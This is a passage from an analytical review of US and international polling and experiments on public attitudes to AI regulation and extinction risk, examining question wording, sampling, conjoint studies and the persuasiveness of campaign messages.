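Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to the identically worded ban by 66% to 21%. Both results come from one survey over two days, so neither a different sample nor the passage of time can explain the 42-point difference in support for the ban. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% preferred the ban to no regulation and guardrails to the ban, because 63% and 66% add up to 129%. The institute concludes that support for a ban reflects opposition to having no regulation more than a desire for prohibition, which seems right.

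But the same reasoning applies to its headline result, in which guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8%. Few politicians propose that AI developers should face no additional rules, so almost any rule would do well against that option. The guardrails option also has an advantage over the ban, because it describes measures that stop AI from evading human control as if companies could simply install them. Many supporters of regulation think that nobody yet knows how to do this, but a respondent who believed the description would have little reason to want a ban. The institute's report presents its central questions as having "the counterargument attached", but the wording of these three mentions no cost of regulation.

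Opinion shifted less on local data centres. When the alternative to a ban was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative came with safety requirements, transparency rules and job protections such as worker retraining, and 47% chose the regulated data centre.

The Future of Life Institute made its alternative stronger still by bundling several policies together. Statement A called for human control of powerful systems, limits on concentrated power, protection for children and families, privacy rights and company liability. Statement B called for fast progress, light rules, narrow liability and letting markets decide what works. A won by 80% to 10%. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) calls this "a clear public mandate" for guardrails on AI development. Respondents clearly rejected Statement B, but someone who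 cares only about chatbots that befriend children would have chosen A as readily as someone who fears extinction. Respondents had already answered five narrower pairs, in which the equivalent of Statement A received between 69% and 77%, so the bundle scored higher than any of its parts. The lowest result, 69% to 16%, was on preventing monopolies.

The alternative a question offers can even change which groups look cautious. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reports on a Fox News survey that asked voters to choose between managing risks carefully and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Caution won by about 80% to 20%, and voters under 30 were more likely to choose it than those aged 65 and over. Five months later, Fox asked voters to choose between protecting public interests and promoting innovation. The totals were almost identical, at 80% to 19%,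 but 88% of the oldest voters chose protection, compared with 66% of those under 30. Older voters probably worry more about China and younger ones care more about innovation, which would explain the reversal without any change in how cautious either group is.

Fox's headline about the first of these polls says that voters want to "go slow", but the option in the question was a "careful" approach. People can want a careful approach without wanting to slow down.

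### Agreement, compromises and costs

Statements that people can only agree or disagree with tend to get the highest support. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, at least 82% of respondents agreed with each of the three such statements, with 86% wanting a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. One of the statements combines two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Someone who doubts the first claim but doesn't object to the second has no clear way to answer.

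Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, probably contributes to these results. If one respondent in ten agrees with any statement and the rest divide 60% to 40% in favour of a ban, 64% will agree with a statement supporting the ban. If the pollster reverses the statement so that it opposes the ban, 46% will agree and 54% will appear to favour a ban. That 10-point difference is close to the 11-point gap between the 69% who agreed with the Future of Life Institute about prohibiting superintelligence and the 58% who told Bryson Gillette that they opposed companies building it, a question on which acquiescence would reduce measured support for a ban. The two questions also differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to acquiescence.

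Differences in agreement between items also suggest that people read the statements rather than agreeing with everything out of habit. The Future of Life Institute placed its superintelligence item among other principles about human control. Between 83% and 85% agreed that humans should remain in control of AI systems, be able to override them and be able to shut them down promptly. Agreement fell to 69% for prohibiting superintelligence, while "not sure" rose to 24%, from around 14% on those principles.

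Asking people about only one side of an issue can give a misleading picture of their views, even when everyone answers sincerely. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes. That figure alone suggests pessimism, but 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable unintended outcomes. The two figures add up to 121%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a technology can have both kinds of outcome.

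Offering a compromise option can draw support from either side. In its spring poll, YouGov asked whether people would support the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws, and 31% said yes, 40% said no and 30% were not sure. The AI Policy Institute gave respondents three options. Half thought states should be free to regulate until Congress passes a law, 20% would let states set their own rules, and 16% would bar states from regulating AI. Support for blocking state laws was about half as high in the poll that offered a compromise. The institute polled likely voters and YouGov polled all adult citizens, which may have contributed to the difference.

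When pollsters mention a drawback, they usually choose one that few respondents expect to harm them. Quinnipiac asked about support for safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, and for them a slower pace is a reason to support the standards. The 86% support might have been lower if the question had mentioned higher prices or a longer wait for a new medicine, since medical research is the one area where most people expect AI to do good.

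Support is lower in the AI Policy Institute questions that present both sides of the argument. In one that included critics' warnings about government influence over private companies and slower American development, 59% supported government testing of advanced models for national security risks and 23% opposed it. In another, which mentioned red tape and slower innovation, 65% supported a formal safety review before release. These are still large majorities, but they are well below the 82% to 86% support for statements presented without any objection. Part of the difference must come from the policies themselves, because it is easier to object to government safety testing than to an off switch.

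The objection that politicians raise most often, losing ground to China, does not seem to sway many people. Only two in ten chose it when Fox's first question offered it as the alternative. Fortune reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did.

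### Randomised tests of wording

Polls by different companies can get different results because of sampling, timing or the policy they ask about, as well as wording. A split-sample experiment gives different versions of a question to random groups within a single survey, so any difference beyond chance must come from the wording.

The few such tests on AI policy have found small effects. In April 2023 YouGov tried three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% among people who heard only the proposal, 61% among those who also heard a case for it, and 60% among those who heard the cases for and against. Opposition was between 19% and 23%. This suggests that quoting worried experts does little to raise support for a pause. Verasight's question began with "Some experts have proposed", for example, and the phrase is unlikely to have added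 more than a few points.

GovAI's *Appendix C* describes an older experiment on the statement that AI should be carefully managed. Each respondent read about "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots", and the choice of term made no difference to their answers.

Changing the available answers affected the results more than changing the wording of the question. In another survey about a pause, which offered a neutral answer, 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it and 20% chose the neutral answer. Support was 7 points lower than in the simplest YouGov version but opposition was no lower, which suggests that some people who say yes to a pause only slightly prefer one. This evidence is weaker than YouGov's experiment because it compares two separate surveys.

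These tests and the AI Policy Institute's results suggest that, in a new poll, adding an argument to the question may shift support by a few points, offering a neutral answer perhaps by more, and changing the alternative offered by 20 or even 40. The type of sample seems to matter less here, since opt-in polls and probability samples give similar figures on similar questions.

### Who should make the rules

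In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Given this distrust, it is surprising that the technology industry came first when Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should regulate AI. Balara reports that 28% chose the industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten thought nobody should.

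The industry led only because the question split government into the states, Congress and the president, which together received 61%. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between federal standards and standards that companies would write and check themselves, 62% chose the government and 24% the companies. Support for government was therefore almost the same in both polls, although their headlines seem to conflict.

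In Fox's May survey, 54% said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility, compared with 51% for the federal government and 39% for the states. Respondents could assign a great deal to more than one. Some may have meant that companies should write the rules, while others may have meant something closer to the opposite, that companies should be held accountable for the damage.

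People can prefer the government to the companies and still lack confidence in it. In the Fox News poll on the use of AI, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, while 36% had some or a great deal of confidence. The first figure has hardly changed since 2023. Supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement were among the few groups in which a majority (57%) was confident. In AP-NORC's poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

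Opinion is also fairly evenly divided on which level of government should act. Annenberg found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead over the states. In Fox's May survey, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats took one position and six in ten Republicans took the other. The AI Policy Institute found a clearer lead for cooperation on shared safety standards, 55% to 26%, but its question included a "not sure" option, which 19% chose.

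Because people trust both companies and government so little, the word "independent" may have raised support considerably in Quinnipiac's question about safety standards. Each respondent could imagine an overseer who is neither a technology executive nor a politician. An actual law would have to name the body that sets the standards and say who appoints its members and who pays for it, and each of those choices would give some of the 86% a reason to object.

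## What people in other countries think about AI risk and international rules

People in most other countries are less worried about AI than Americans are, but few are enthusiastic about it. The most careful comparison is a Pew Research Center survey from the spring of 2025, which asked people in 25 countries how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel. Outside the United States, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults by phone in 13 countries, face to face in 10, and through a probability-based panel in Australia. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). Because the question was about daily life, the answers are weak evidence about fear of extinction.

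Many people in poorer countries had no view because they had heard little or nothing about AI. In the survey, 49% of people in Kenya and 43% in Indonesia had heard nothing about it. The share who had heard a lot tended to be higher in countries with higher income per person (a correlation of 0.81).

Gallup and Pew each published a survey of 37 countries within a week of each other in September 2026. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*), though people in Western countries were still very worried (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Pew found that more people expected AI to reduce jobs than to add them, and that people were also pessimistic about inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Both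 results can be true, since someone can like AI and still expect it to put people out of work.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG covered more countries but relied on online panels, surveying over 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Only 43% thought current regulation was adequate, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*. KPMG, which sells advice on AI, helped pay for the research, as Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) disclose in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

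### Are Asians optimistic and English speakers fearful?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data about AI, describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic, and North America and Europe as more sceptical. Pew's 2025 figures only partly support a common version of this claim, that Asian publics are optimistic about AI and English-speaking publics are afraid of it.

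| Country | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 44% |
| Australia | 49% | 38% | 13% | 65% |
| Canada | 45% | 45% | 9% | 64% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 57% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 74% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 41% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 89% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 55% |
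| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% | 37% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 36% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 46% |

Worry was indeed lower in all four of these Asian countries than in the four rich English-speaking ones. But people there mostly have mixed feelings, so "optimistic" is the wrong word. Excited people outnumbered concerned ones in only two of the 25 countries, South Korea and Israel. In Indonesia, the only Southeast Asian country in the survey, more than twice as many people were concerned as excited. Indonesians had a lot of trust in their own government to regulate AI, which fits Stanford's report, but the Japanese trusted theirs less than the British, Canadians or Australians did.

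Language doesn't explain much either. Italians and Brazilians were about as worried as Americans, while Nigerians, whose official language is English, were among the least worried.

Online surveys probably exaggerate optimism in poorer countries. In many of the countries Pew surveyed, people who were online almost constantly were less worried about AI than people who were online less often. In Greece, 20% of constant users were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of less frequent users. An online panel in a country where many people rarely use the internet will miss many of the less enthusiastic, along with much of the rural population. In India, where Pew interviewed people in person, 35% had heard nothing about AI and 26% did not answer the question about concern and excitement, and an online panel would include few such people.

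Online sampling may have skewed the Melbourne study's comparison between countries. People in emerging economies reported more AI training and literacy than people in advanced ones, according to *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), but Pew found that awareness of AI was higher in advanced economies. Training and awareness are different things, but this reversal would be expected if online panels in poorer countries consist largely of educated people in cities. Online panels can't explain the low level of worry in Japan and South Korea, because Pew interviewed people there by phone.

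### What kinds of rules people prefer

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested which features of AI regulation people want. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random, to measure how much each feature matters. Every respondent saw nine pairs of proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply at either the national or the international level. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and then rated both from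 1 to 7.

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a proposal's chance of being chosen. An asterisk marks a result that could easily be due to chance. The last column shows average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation.

| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Government instead of firms | International instead of national | Support for regulation |
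|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 | 5.54 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 | 5.30 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* | 5.40 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 | 5.07 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 | 5.28 |
| India | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 | 4.77 |
| China | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 | 5.59 |
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 | 5.28 |

Safety mattered about four times as much as either of the other features. The two proposals in a pair had the same aim in three-sevenths of cases, so the 12.5-point difference understates the preference for safety. When the aims differed, people chose safety about 61% of the time. By the same calculation, they chose international rules over national ones only about 53% of the time.

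Most people seem to find all of the options acceptable. Even the least popular combination (innovation, firms and national rules) had an average rating of about 4.5, above the midpoint of 4, compared with about 4.8 for the most popular (safety, government and international rules). People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable had a stronger preference for safety, while being on the political left or right made little difference. Preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs than among those with none of these. If policymakers resemble the first group, they may underestimate how much the rest of the public wants safety to come first.

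Lundgren and Tallberg overstate their results when they write that citizens in all seven countries prefer safety to innovation, because the gap is not statistically significant in India or China. The Indian data are also noisy. An attention check asked respondents to tick only "radio" and "TikTok", and 53% of Indian respondents failed it. The panel included so few Indians with little education that the weighting counted some of them 17 times. By a standard approximation, weights this uneven make the Indian sample of 2,060 only about as precise as an evenly weighted sample of 300. Random clicking pulls every difference towards zero, so Indians may care more about safety than the table shows.

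Translation is another reason for caution in comparing countries. The researchers wrote the questionnaire in English and had professionals translate it. The usual German and Chinese words for "safety", for example, also mean "security", which could bring to mind crime or war. Everyone within a country read the same words, so comparing proposals within a country is more reliable than comparing countries such as Germany and Britain.

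### Britain

British people are more worried about AI than people in most countries, though less than Americans. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons in the polling company's 32-country survey said products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with an average of 50%. Only 29% said such products excited them. Pew's figures for Britain look milder, with 39% mainly concerned and 13% mainly excited, but Pew also offered a middle answer, which 46% chose.

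Women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned (47% to 32%), and people aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 (46% to 31%). Britain also had the strongest preference for safety in the conjoint experiment. When two proposals differed in their aim, Britons chose the one aimed at safety about 69% of the time.

Britons trusted the European Union to regulate AI (56%) about as much as they trusted their own country (57%), and far more than they trusted the United States (37%) or China (24%). Trust in the EU on AI was lower among people with a favourable view of the right-wing party Reform UK (46%) than among those with an unfavourable view (63%).

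### Brazil

Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face and found that 48% were mainly concerned about AI, although 30% had heard nothing about it. The age gap was much wider than in Britain: 60% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 32% of those under 35. Only 36% trusted Brazil to regulate AI effectively, about the same as trusted the United States (35%) or China (32%), while 26% trusted the EU.

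This distrust may explain why Brazilians in the conjoint experiment slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private companies where the state is poorly equipped to govern complex technology. The South African result is harder to explain by distrust alone, because 64% there trusted their country to regulate AI, yet respondents in the experiment showed no preference for government over firms.

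### China

Pew did not include China in its 2025 survey, so the best evidence on Chinese opinion comes from the conjoint experiment. Of the seven publics, Chinese respondents were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity, and they also agreed most strongly that it needs regulation. They most strongly preferred government rules to company rules, and were the only public to prefer national rules to international ones.

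Some of this may reflect how people in China answer surveys. Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to a different way of using rating scales. This could also have raised China's score for supporting regulation, so its narrow lead over Britain means little. The choices between proposals avoid this problem because respondents had to pick one from each pair.

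Political caution is harder to rule out. The study classifies China as a closed autocracy, and a Chinese citizen may hesitate to say in an online survey that companies should make rules instead of the government. The experiment partly hides respondents' motives, since they could have chosen a proposal for any of its three features. Still, nobody can tell how much of the 10.5-point preference for government is sincere.

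Caution or politeness may affect answers in other countries too. In India, 89% of respondents told Pew's interviewers in person that they trusted their country to regulate AI, and 4% expressed distrust. But in the anonymous online experiment, Indians showed no clear preference for government over technology firms. The samples and questions differed, but the contrast is a reason to be wary of the 89% figure.

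### International rules and national sovereignty

The conjoint experiment described the international option as rules "agreed internationally by many countries" and mentioned no loss of control over national policy, so it did not test whether people would accept international AI rules at a cost to national sovereignty. Sovereignty came up only in an earlier question, which asked whether the respondent's country should work with others to solve global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. People who agreed favoured international AI rules, while people who disagreed had almost no preference between international and national ones. The second group might have rejected international rules if the proposal had let foreign inspectors into their country's data centres.

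Support for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, where they added 5.0 points to a proposal's chance of being chosen, compared with 2.2 for the workplace and 1.6 for policing. This makes sense, because a country that bans its own autonomous weapons can still be attacked with another country's.

Support for international rules was weakest in the United States and China, whose cooperation matters most because they lead in AI development. Americans had no clear preference, which fits the nearly even split in a Fox News poll on coordinating with other countries. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, most strongly for warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the major powers' approaches often differ from what citizens want. They have good evidence for this on safety in the United States, but China's state-led national approach is close to what its citizens chose.

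People's willingness to accept international rules may also depend on who leads in writing them. In the median country in Pew's 2025 survey, 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Trust varied widely between countries. For example, 79% of Nigerians, 64% of Indonesians and 61% of Kenyans trusted China, but only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese did. Nigerians trusted the United States as much as China, and trusted both far more than their own country (46%).

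These answers seem to depend more on general feelings about each power than on its AI policy. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Many people already distrust the American or Chinese government, so they would start out distrusting an AI agreement that government appeared to control, whatever the agreement's rules said.

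## Experiments on how messages about AI risk change opinion

A poll of what people think can't show what would change their minds. To find that out, researchers can randomly assign people to groups, as in the split-sample tests of question wording, but show each group a different message before asking everyone the same questions. Some widely quoted results about AI messages come from studies without random groups, which makes them much harder to interpret.

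### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants came from the survey company Prolific, in samples balanced for ideology and gender.

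Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its present dangers, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the sets would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened.

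The table compares the group that read about existential threats with the control group. The last column gives the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want this below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
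| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
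| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, as it would if 28 in every 100 people moved up one step and nobody else moved. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm also rose, although only one rise was clearly more than chance. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm.

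The exception is in the second experiment, where the perceived impact of immediate harm fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing statistical significance. The third experiment did not reproduce the fall, and its result is precise enough to make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. A simple average of the two experiments gives a drop of about 0.15 points. The article's title is therefore a little too firm, but any such distraction is probably small.

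Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones. Their participants rated immediate harms as more likely within ten years, but some of those harms are already happening, so the ratings are weak evidence of which danger people care about more. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. It would be strange to believe that human extinction matters no more than biased decisions, so many participants may have used the impact scale loosely.

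Ratings are also an imperfect test of distraction, because someone can rate both dangers highly and still spend all their time on one of them. Attention is scarcer for institutions, which have limited budgets and staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether talk of extinction affects research funding or what regulators work on. Hoes herself was cautious, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

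### One reading session and months of news

Reading a longer text can also change people's views of AI within an hour. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 815 responses from Americans recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions before and after reading a packet of article excerpts. Ninety-seven of them read the "Doomsday" packet, which contained excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society as less positive and were less confident that testing could make AI systems safe. Their answers about loss of control did not clearly change.

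The result on society is more reliable than the one on safety testing. The researchers asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so some of that shift may come from the questions. They also compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, not with people who read other packets.

Those other packets tested the common complaint that AI journalism misleads readers by describing machines as if they were people. Some participants read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read only that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured little or no difference between human-like and neutral wording. The articles' claims about danger seem to have mattered more than whether their wording was human-like.

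In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, five headlines raised a rating by a quarter of a point, but this doesn't show that a year of headlines would raise it far more. The experiments took place in 2024, after warnings about extinction had filled the news in the spring of 2023. Many people in the control group had probably heard the message already, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines. Later headlines may add less and less. The researchers also measured opinion straight after the reading, so they can't tell whether the effect lasted a week. Concern about extinction can fade, as it did in US polls between April 2023 and late 2024.

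Survey experiments also make people read closely. Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 each and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. Most people scrolling past a story about AI will take in much less. They will also come across people who disagree with it, which participants in these experiments did not.

But an experiment could miss much of the influence of news. A story that runs for months gives people time to talk about it with friends and hear politicians respond, and it may make people pay more attention to AI without changing how dangerous they think it is. Hou and colleagues note that an effect too small for their study to detect could still matter if a message reached a very large population or the same people repeatedly. A single session gives good evidence that a message can change answers and in which direction, but not of how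 large or lasting the change would be across a country.

### Extinction or nearby harms as a campaign message

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction fail to mobilise the public, and that campaigners should talk about jobs, children and relationships instead. They work at the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They also want strong rules against catastrophic risks, so their disagreement with campaigners who warn about extinction is over tactics.

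Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction might fail. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself seems unrealistic. They also engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody can relate a machine takeover to theirs. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI.

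Films about nuclear war have moved the public, which is a problem for the first reason in particular. The paper counts *The Day After*, a 1983 film, among its successes. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That answer fits the point about personal experience but doesn't defend the point about death, since a film about nuclear war also forcefully reminds people of death.

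Their main new evidence is a message test on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. It used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Every participant answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages, and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs came first and those about children second. Weapons of mass destruction were in the middle. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last.

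This method only compares messages with one another. The study had no control group that saw no message, so the results don't show whether any theme, even the first or last in the ranking, persuaded people. In the body of the paper, existential risk ranks worst or second worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's description of it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is an overstatement.

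People are also poor at predicting what will move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* reports a field test, on 350,000 people, of online adverts for a talk by the protest group Extinction Rebellion. The adverts varied in imagery and tone. People had told the researchers that a gentle and polite climate message would motivate them, but the field test found the opposite.

A randomised trial supports the argument better. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 study by the British research group Social Change Lab. The group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index of mobilisation, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants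 had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The best theme scores exactly 100, so the index has probably been scaled to that theme. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean it was only a seventh as effective at producing signatures. The post doesn't give the number of signatures for each group, which would be the most useful figure. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding proposal on Manifund for such experiments, Social Change Lab warned that messages that work in controlled settings may not mobilise people in the real world.

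Extinction was a weak theme in both the American and British studies, which makes that conclusion fairly credible. The results are less consistent on what should replace it. Jobs won easily in the American test, which had no environmental theme, but scored well behind environmental harms in Britain.

The difference between present and future harms is also probably not the important one. In the message test, weapons of mass destruction, which could kill millions but which few Americans have experienced, were a more effective topic than two everyday concerns. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an earlier experiment in which the most compelling story was about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. That story was invented and set in the future, while the others came from real news reports. A specific victim may matter more than whether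 the harm has happened yet.

Trippenbach and colleagues also use internet searches as evidence of public indifference. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, apart from a peak in May 2023, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after reports about the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. But this compares a breaking story about one boy with a general warning that had been around for years, so it can't separate the effect of the theme from that of the news. The polling evidence is also unclear. The paper describes concern about loss of control as steady at around 60%, while the LessWrong post cites a Seismic survey in which it fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

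All of this dates from before September 2026, when a researcher's resignation made extinction a national story in the United States. The claim that three years of warnings had produced no mass mobilisation was reasonable when the paper came out in November 2025, but we can't infer from it how people respond once the subject is already in the news.

The last step in the paper's argument is that anger about nearby harms could lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. Public pressure after a suicide linked to a chatbot, for instance, might produce safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the pressure might produce only age limits on chatbots. No message experiment can show which rules would result, because that depends on what legislators do.

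### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Pollsters have since asked people whether they agree with it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed in July 2023, and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

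As with Quinnipiac's question about concern, people can agree with the statement without thinking extinction is likely, and the tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes may add to the total. The statement also doesn't mention any policy or tradeoff. The 70% is therefore best read as the share of voters who didn't think the subject was absurd, not the share who wanted governments to put it ahead of other problems.

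Kestin and Soares asked the audience of a public talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about the same statement. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent about 13 minutes presenting the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then led a 35-minute conversation that included counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after.

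Strong agreement with the statement rose from 73% to 85%, a net increase of 11 people, and total agreement rose from 93% to 96%. The audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. That exaggerates the change, because people chose from a few broad bands. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants didn't change their estimate.

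The attendees' views were very unusual even before the event. Their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although the Harvard question asked them to assume that companies would face little outside interference. The share who already agreed with the statement was 53 points higher than among Harvard undergraduates two years earlier. Age and two more years of AI news may explain some of that gap, but it is much larger than the 3 points that the event added. The final 96% therefore reflects who chose to attend far more than what they heard.

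Self-selection also limits what the change can show. Only about six of the 89 did not already agree with the statement, so the study can show supporters becoming firmer but provides almost no evidence of how sceptics would react to the same talk.

Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the 12-point rise in strong agreement came from the arguments. People may answer differently the second time simply because they have thought about the question for an hour. They may also feel some pressure to agree with a speaker in the room, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if none of them changed their minds, the rise would be about 9 points. A better test would have taken people who wanted to attend, randomly assigned them to this talk or one on another subject, and given both groups the same survey.

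Newcomers' opinions changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that such events can persuade newcomers. But if people have few existing opinions on a subject, the next speaker may persuade them of the opposite just as easily.

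Asking people whether they have changed their minds is weaker evidence still, because anyone who has just read a set of warnings can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. In Wilson's pilot study, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% reported being more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. *Effective AI Outreach*, a write-up of the pilot that calls for a mass movement, gives the sample as 100 people. Hoes and Gilardi found far smaller changes in their much larger randomised experiments.

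### Who delivers the warning

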